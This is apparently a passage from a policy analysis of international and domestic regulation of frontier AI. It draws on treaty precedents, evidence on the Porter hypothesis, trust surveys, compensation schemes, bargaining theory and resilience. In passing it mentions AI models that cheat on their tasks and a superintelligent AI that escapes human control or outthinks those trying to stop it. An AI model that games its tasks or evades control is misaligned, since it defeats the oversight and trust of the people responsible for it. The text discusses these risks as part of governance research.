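| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | A few hundred laboratories | Colleagues and funders could see most work | Safer experiments, weakened bacteria | Small, but about to grow | Strong at first, then faded |
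| Biological weapons | A few governments | Very hard; laboratories have peaceful uses | Nuclear and conventional weapons | None for the weapons | Strong |
| Frontier AI | A handful of companies, mainly in two countries | Large data centres are visible; their purpose is not | Less capable or narrower models | Enormous | Divided |

Like CFCs, frontier AI has a few leading producers, some of which want rules that bind their competitors. But CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, and the company could sell its customers another gas that kept food just as cold. The obvious substitute for a model too dangerous to release is a weaker model, which customers don't want when a rival offers a stronger one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that AI moves faster and involves more kinds of actor than the environmental problems governments have dealt with. In the ozone case, the public could also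 picture a hole in the sky and the skin cancer it might cause, which *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists among the reasons the problem was easier than it looks.

The Montreal Protocol banned its members from trading ozone-depleting substances with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. For AI, the nearest equivalent is restricting access to advanced chips, which few countries can make. But China can't escape US export controls on chips by accepting safety rules, so the controls give it no reason to join an agreement.

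People who want an international AI agency usually look to the NPT as a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts it among the strongest precedents for binding limits with inspections, while *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that critics point to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement. Iraq, for example, hid a weapons programme from the agency in the 1980s. A more basic problem is that the NPT kept other countries from catching up with the leaders, while the greatest danger from AI may come from the leaders themselves. A similar AI treaty might stop a dozen countries from building frontier models but leave American and Chinese developers free to race. The 1963 test ban did restrain the leaders, but only by moving their tests underground. A treaty that limited the release of models but not their training could fail in the same way, because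 a company could keep using its strongest models internally to build better ones.

The pause on recombinant DNA is the closest precedent for researchers restraining themselves, and employees of frontier developers have asked for something similar. But biologists depended on one public funder that could punish them, while frontier developers raise money from investors who expect them to advance. The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of relying on promises that nobody can check. Giving up AI would be harder, because the US thought it didn't need the biological weapons it gave up, and no government thinks that about AI.

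An agreement on AI would also need a way to end once it had served its purpose, which these treaties lacked. A ban on CFCs or smallpox weapons can last forever, because nobody expects them to become safe. But most supporters of limits on AI want to relax them once developers know how to control more capable systems. Finke examined the termination clauses of earlier treaties, including the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end. The clauses mainly dealt with countries that wanted to leave early.

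Finke suggests a fixed-term limit on the computing power used to train a model, while a new international body works out what would make it safe to raise the limit. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which would give the others some time to respond, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. He assumes, however, that the governments would already fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war, and neither the US nor the Chinese government acts as if it does.

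## Could well-designed rules serve everyone's interests?

The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because most countries did better inside the treaty than they would have done outside it. Some supporters of AI regulation think good rules could do the same for companies and governments. Suleyman writes that containment needs "a completely new set of incentives for all parties", which he calls a grand bargain. The case for such a bargain rests on four premises:

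1. A catastrophe would hurt AI companies and governments as well as the public.
2. Rules that bind every competitor remove the penalty for being careful.
3. Trust and clear law lead more people and businesses to use AI and invest in it.
4. The public gains enough to compensate anyone who still loses.

If all four were true, nobody would have a selfish reason to oppose the rules. Each is true only some of the time.

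### Would companies and governments suffer too?

A catastrophe can hurt a company even if a rival caused it. American nuclear operators learned this in 1979, when the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island turned much of the public against the whole industry. Within the year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and rates them. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credited it with making plants much safer.

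But a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $200 billion, but the company's is $10 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more than $10 billion to prevent the disaster. Its executives may care about more than money, though, especially if the disaster could kill them.

Some harms also benefit the people who cause them. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is less afraid of extinction than of people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill one another. A government that uses AI to track down its opponents doesn't suffer along with them. So the first premise, like the assurance game, mainly applies to an AI that escapes human control.

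### Does a common rule make caution affordable?

In the race between two companies, an enforced penalty for racing could leave both better off. Regulation can also help careful companies when customers can't see how careful they are. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) reviews economic models in which buyers can't tell clean products from dirty ones. Fierce competition can then leave only dirty products on the market, because nobody will pay extra for cleanliness they can't verify. In other models, buyers judge the whole industry together, so a company that cleans up shares the credit with rivals that don't. AI customers are in a similar position, since few can test whether a model would help somebody build a weapon.

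However, a common rule burdens some companies more than others. A leader that already pays for outside evaluators loses little when the law requires them, while a company behind it has to catch up on safety as well as capability. Sacks's objection about small developers is an extreme case of this. A rule also affects only the companies it covers, so an American law would not reduce the disadvantage of being cautious when competing with a Chinese developer that sells outside the United States.

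### Can regulation pay for itself?

In 1991 Michael Porter, who teaches business strategy at Harvard, argued that strict environmental rules often make companies more competitive. Pollution is often wasted material, so a company that has to cut it may discover a cheaper way to work. Most economists were sceptical, because companies would already be cutting pollution if it saved money. Porter replied that managers miss profitable opportunities all the time, because they lack information or don't want to change their routines.

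Researchers now test three versions of this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis:

- Weak: well-designed regulation leads companies to innovate.
- Strong: those innovations often save companies more than the regulation costs them.
- Narrow: flexible rules, which set a goal and let companies choose how to reach it, produce more innovation than rules that prescribe a method.

The weak version has fairly good support. One early study of American industries found that when pollution-control costs rose by 1%, spending on research and development rose by 0.15%. The strong version has less support. A survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries found that stricter rules led to innovation that improved business performance, but the gains offset only part of what the rules cost. Ambec and colleagues concluded that most evidence from individual companies and industries went against the strong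 version.

They also pointed out that most studies hadn't allowed time for innovations to produce benefits. One that did, covering 17 manufacturing industries in Quebec, found that stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year, but gains in the third and fourth years more than made up for the loss.

Later reviews don't support the strong version either. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) collected more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect in either direction. Benefits were more likely to appear for a whole country or region than for a single company or industry. That pattern would make lobbying even more lopsided, because some of the companies that would gain don't exist yet and so can't lobby.

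Lah and Kotnik (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis*, examined 84 highly cited papers from 2016 to 2022. These papers usually confirmed the weak version and rejected the strong and narrow ones much more often. *Mapping the Evolving Landscape of Porter Hypothesis*, a review of 1,035 publications, also finds support for the weak version, but it finds consistent support for the narrow one too. Counting papers can't settle this disagreement because researchers measure flexibility and innovation in many different ways.

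The parallel with AI depends on whether safety work brings developers a benefit comparable to recovering wasted material, and some of it does. Customers don't want a model that cheats on its tasks, so a developer that fixes this also gets a better product. Good security keeps competitors from stealing a model's weights. But hardly any customers will pay more for a model because it refuses to help with biological weapons, and a compulsory 90-day wait brings the developer no such benefit.

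*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, provides some evidence for an AI equivalent of the weak version. In several studies, employees who worked on responsible AI said that existing or expected regulation helped them persuade their companies to invest in it. This worked best in companies that already had strong legal departments. However, a bigger budget for responsible AI doesn't prove that the products became safer, and it isn't evidence either way about whether the company made more money.

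### Trust and legal certainty

AI companies might also gain from regulation if it made people more willing to use their products. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) argues that distrust slows the adoption of new technologies. The best evidence on trust comes from University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In its statistical model, the strongest predictor of trust in AI, at 0.62, combined a belief that current safeguards are adequate with confidence in the institutions that develop and use AI. Expecting benefits from AI scored 0.23, and worrying about its risks only −0.08. Separately, 84% of people said they would be more willing to trust AI if laws or policies governed its responsible use.

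These figures don't show that a new law would raise trust, because people who trust institutions in general may trust both the regulators and the AI. Also, 83% of respondents weren't aware of any law or policy on AI in their own country. In Germany, the share who thought existing rules were adequate fell from 41% in 2022 to 31% in 2024, the year the EU adopted its AI Act. None of the Act's duties had taken effect at the time of the survey, so the drop isn't a fair test of the Act, but it does suggest that passing a law is not enough to reassure people.

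Distrust doesn't seem to keep many people from using AI either. According to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 66% of respondents used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries with earlier figures, trust had fallen since 2022 while use had grown. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* describes a similar combination of worry and weekly use in Britain. Trust probably matters more for a medical diagnosis than for help with an email, so a developer that wants to sell to hospitals has more to gain from rules that convince people to trust AI than one that sells a chatbot.

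Businesses have more reason than individuals to care about legal certainty, because they can be sued. According to EU figures for 2025 reported by BCCI, Bulgaria's chamber of commerce and industry, about 54% of firms that had considered AI but didn't use it gave unclear legal consequences as a reason, while 70% said they lacked expertise. But this whole group made up only 11% of EU firms with at least ten employees, so unclear law was a stated obstacle for roughly 6% of the total. Many of the others had never considered using AI.

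Regulation can clarify the law, but it can also make it less clear. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) cites several studies in which uncertainty about how to comply with AI rules made companies hesitate to invest. The delays to the EU's technical standards are an example. A company that must have an audit but doesn't know what the auditor will look for may be worse off than one with no audit requirement.

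Still, AI use in Europe has grown quickly. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, while the EU was adopting its AI Act and starting to apply it. In Germany the share reached 37% in 2026, according to Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class*. The Act didn't stop businesses from adopting AI, though it may have slowed them down or reassured some. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* argues that shortages of capital and skills hold Europe back more than the Act does.

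Clear rules might bring AI companies some extra customers, but the evidence doesn't suggest they would bring enough to make strict rules profitable. The argument that rules can benefit everyone therefore depends heavily on compensating those who lose from them.

### Paying the losers

Suppose a proposed rule costs the leading developer 10, a trailing developer 30 and a chip supplier 20, and brings the public an expected benefit of 100. The public could pay the three companies the 60 they lose and still be 40 better off.

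| Party | Effect of the rule | Compensation | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Following developer | −30 | +30 | 0 |
| Chip supplier | −20 | +20 | 0 |
| Public | +100 | −60 | +40 |

If the risk were half as large, the public's benefit would fall to 50. That is less than the companies' losses of 60, so no payment could leave everyone at least as well off as before. People who agree on every cost and on how bad a disaster would be can still disagree about whether a deal is possible, simply because they disagree about how likely the disaster is.

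Informed people disagree about the probability of catastrophe by far more than a factor of two. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated in September 2026 that AI had a greater than 10% chance of causing human extinction within ten years. Franzen wrote his article partly to explain why he wasn't worried. Even a single expert can give very different numbers. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI scientists, as saying that he would tell governments the risk was 10% over 20 years, and as saying in 2024 that he actually thought it was above 50%.

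The companies don't have to believe in the danger to accept a deal, since the payment covers their losses either way. But disagreement about the danger blocks a deal when it divides the people who have to approve the payment. For example, a bill that spends 60 will look like a loss to a president who thinks the benefit is 50.

A conditional rule can sometimes avoid this problem. Suppose the rule prevents 200 of harm if the next generation of models is dangerous, and nothing if it isn't. One senator thinks there is a 50% chance of danger, so she expects a benefit of 100. Another thinks the chance is 25% and expects 50. If a reliable test could reveal the danger in time, Congress could apply the rule, and pay the compensation, only when a model failed. The rule would then produce a net gain of 140 whenever it applied. The first senator would expect a gain of 70 and the second 35, so both could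 vote for it. Current tests aren't good enough for this.

Governments sometimes pay people who lose from a change in policy. In 2004 Congress ended the limits on American tobacco production that had kept prices high. It paid growers and owners of the growing rights about $10 billion, funded by charges on tobacco manufacturers and importers. But voters who distrust technology companies would probably resent paying them to stop endangering people, and the promise of payment might encourage other companies to become dangerous. Compensation for an AI law would more likely take the form of research grants, government contracts or legal protection, which are less visible than cash but harder to match to each company's losses.

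### Why governments and companies miss deals that would help both

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people whose interests conflict can bargain their way to an efficient result. If a factory's smoke costs a laundry next door more than a filter would cost the factory, one of them will pay for the filter. Who pays depends on their legal rights, but either way the smoke stops. This works only if bargaining costs little and courts enforce the deal.

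The political Coase theorem applies the same reasoning to governments. If a law would produce more gains than losses, the winners should be able to pay the losers to accept it, whoever holds power. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Daron Acemoglu explained why this often fails. A court can make a factory keep its promise, but no higher authority can hold a government or its successors to promises about how they will use their power later.

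Since 1962 the American government has promised help to workers who lose their jobs to imports, partly to win support for freer trade. In July 2022 Congress let the programme close to new applicants, while the imports continued. A developer that accepted strict rules in return for ten years of payments would similarly risk losing the payments while the rules stayed in force.

Companies have trouble making believable promises too. Suppose frontier developers offer to accept strict limits in 2030 if Congress keeps the rules light until then. By 2030 they might be so rich, and the economy so dependent on them, that no Congress would dare to enforce the deal. Legislators who foresee this will want strict rules now, even if both sides would have preferred to wait.

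*The Political Coase Theorem* describes a laboratory experiment on this problem. Groups reached better outcomes when players had more ways to make binding promises, even when using them meant that someone had to give up power. The players had far less at stake than a government or an AI company would, but the findings fit Acemoglu's explanation.

International agreements are harder still. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why countries fight when war is so costly. Suppose two countries are disputing territory worth 100. Country A has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10, so A can expect 50 from fighting and B can expect 30. Any agreement that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both of them, so they ought to be able to settle.

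Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach an agreement. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to exaggerate. The other is that one side may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep to the agreement. He was less convinced by the explanation that some things can't be divided, because countries can usually make side payments or bring in other issues.

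AI companies have the same reason to exaggerate when they negotiate over a rule. In the example, the companies' real losses were 10, 30 and 20. If they claimed 15, 50 and 40 to get larger payments, their claims would add up to 105. A government that believed them would drop a rule whose benefit was 100, although everyone could have gained from it. Access to the companies' accounts would help the government check their claims, as would outside experts who know what compliance costs.

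Both of Fearon's problems apply to AI. Neither the US nor China wants to reveal how capable its best secret models are. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the problem of promises is more dangerous. If one country is about to build superintelligence, its promise not to dominate the others may be worthless, because soon nobody could enforce it. A rival might attack before then. If this is right, the US and China would find it easier to reach an agreement while neither has a decisive lead.

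Even if everyone gives honest numbers and keeps their promises, they still have to divide the gains. The example leaves 40 to share. If all three companies could block the rule, each might demand its own costs plus the whole 40, and the demands would total 180. AI companies have no formal veto over legislation, which makes this problem less severe, but a senator whose vote is essential can bargain in the same way on their behalf.

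### Concessions that could win support

A deal may be possible. For *Governance at a Crossroads*, Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025) interviewed technology executives, members of Congress and their staff, and found several areas where industry and legislators agreed. The researchers propose that government and industry write standards together and that private auditors compete to check compliance. Opponents' remaining objections differ, and so do the concessions that might answer them, but each concession would reduce safety.

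Size thresholds answer Sacks's objection and appeal to start-ups and their investors. But they can miss dangerous models from small developers, and they become less effective as the cost of reaching a given ability falls. If developers need half as much computing power each year to match today's best models, after three years a model trained with an eighth of the computing power will be as capable, and a fixed computing threshold will miss it. A revenue threshold would also miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a regulator add any model that shows a specified dangerous ability, though start-ups would then lose some of the certainty they were promised.

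A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, would win over governors and many of the safety groups that rejected preemption. It would directly reduce safety very little, but it would give companies less reason to support the bill, which may make it less likely to pass. American law on car pollution offers a compromise. California can ask the federal government for permission to set stricter standards, and other states can adopt either California's standards or the federal ones, so carmakers face two sets of rules instead of fifty. But in 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked several of California's permissions. A state's right to set stricter rules would be more secure if it didn't require federal approval.

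Developers and their insurers would value legal protection for companies that follow the rules. Steamboat owners got something similar in 1852, when Congress stopped presuming that they were to blame for explosions. But a company with full immunity has no reason to do more than the rules require, even if it discovers a risk that the regulator has missed, and its victims get nothing. A weaker protection would treat compliance as evidence of care but let victims show that the company knew the rules weren't enough. Another would cap damages, as the Price-Anderson Act has done for nuclear operators since 1957. Operators must now carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund if the damage from an accident exceeds their coverage. Critics call the cap a subsidy, because the public could bear the cost of a very large disaster.

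Automatic review addresses the fear that Congress will get the details wrong. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, warn that detailed rules for a new technology can freeze early assumptions into law. The default outcome if nobody acts on a review matters more than how often reviews take place. Opponents can easily end a rule that expires by default, while a bad rule that stays in force by default may last for decades. A reasonable compromise would keep basic duties, such as reporting incidents, in force until Congress repeals them, and let detailed testing requirements expire unless a regulator renews them.

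Workers and poorer countries, who might otherwise get little from AI except its risks, could gain from a share of windfall profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits above some enormous level, such as 1% of the world's economic output. Companies might agree because they doubt they will ever earn so much. Sharing could also make racing a little less attractive by narrowing the gap between winning and losing. But a company that rich could probably get out of its promise. A public fund that owned shares in the companies from the start would be harder for them to evade, though governments and citizens who depended on its dividends would have a reason to oppose anything that slowed AI down.

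A bill that included all these concessions might pass easily but achieve little. Exempting small developers, protecting large ones from lawsuits and letting the duties expire would satisfy most of the industry, but the public's benefit might fall from 100 to 20. The most useful concessions are those that opponents value highly but that reduce safety very little. Using the same reporting deadlines and test formats in every state is probably the best example, because it saves companies money without letting them take more risks.

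### Should society prepare for AI instead?

All this assumes that limits on frontier AI are worth bargaining for. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think many people put too much weight on such limits. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable the models are. They note that the industry's chief executives and some of its fiercest critics both assume superintelligence would sweep aside every institution in its way. That assumption makes slowing AI look like the main way to stay safe, but many other defences become available without it.

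Kapoor and colleagues want to make resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, central to AI policy. This could mean fixing software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA, or making sure that a hospital can keep working when its computers fail. Such defences work no matter who built the AI or where. This matters because Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case a law that restrains five American companies would protect people only until others catch up.

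Resilience also avoids most of the bargaining problems. A hospital can install a backup system without China's agreement, and no developer loses money from it. In the earlier example, if better defences halved the damage from a disaster, the public's benefit from the rule would fall from 100 to 50 and the rule would no longer be worth its cost. But resilience is still politically difficult. It is a form of disaster preparation, and Healy and Malhotra found that voters don't reward presidents for preparing for disasters.

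The main reply is that people can't recover from some disasters. Bensinger and his co-authors, several of whom work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Backup systems wouldn't help against an AI that could outthink everyone who tried to stop it. This reply depends on two claims that Kapoor and colleagues doubt or want to test: that such an AI could arrive soon, and that human institutions would do little to slow it down. As evidence of AI's current limits, Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents. But the rejections show only what those agents couldn't do yet, and Kapoor and colleagues also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

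Someone who is unsure who is right has good reason to want both resilience and limits. Resilience makes most sense against cyberattacks, fraud and job losses, which will happen repeatedly and people can learn from, and limits on frontier development against a disaster that could happen only once. The two also help each other. Replacing a hospital's old software takes years, while new models appear every few months, and Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. Rules for frontier developers can also give defenders information they need. A power company can prepare better for an attack if developers have to report their newest models' abilities before criminals have anything similar.
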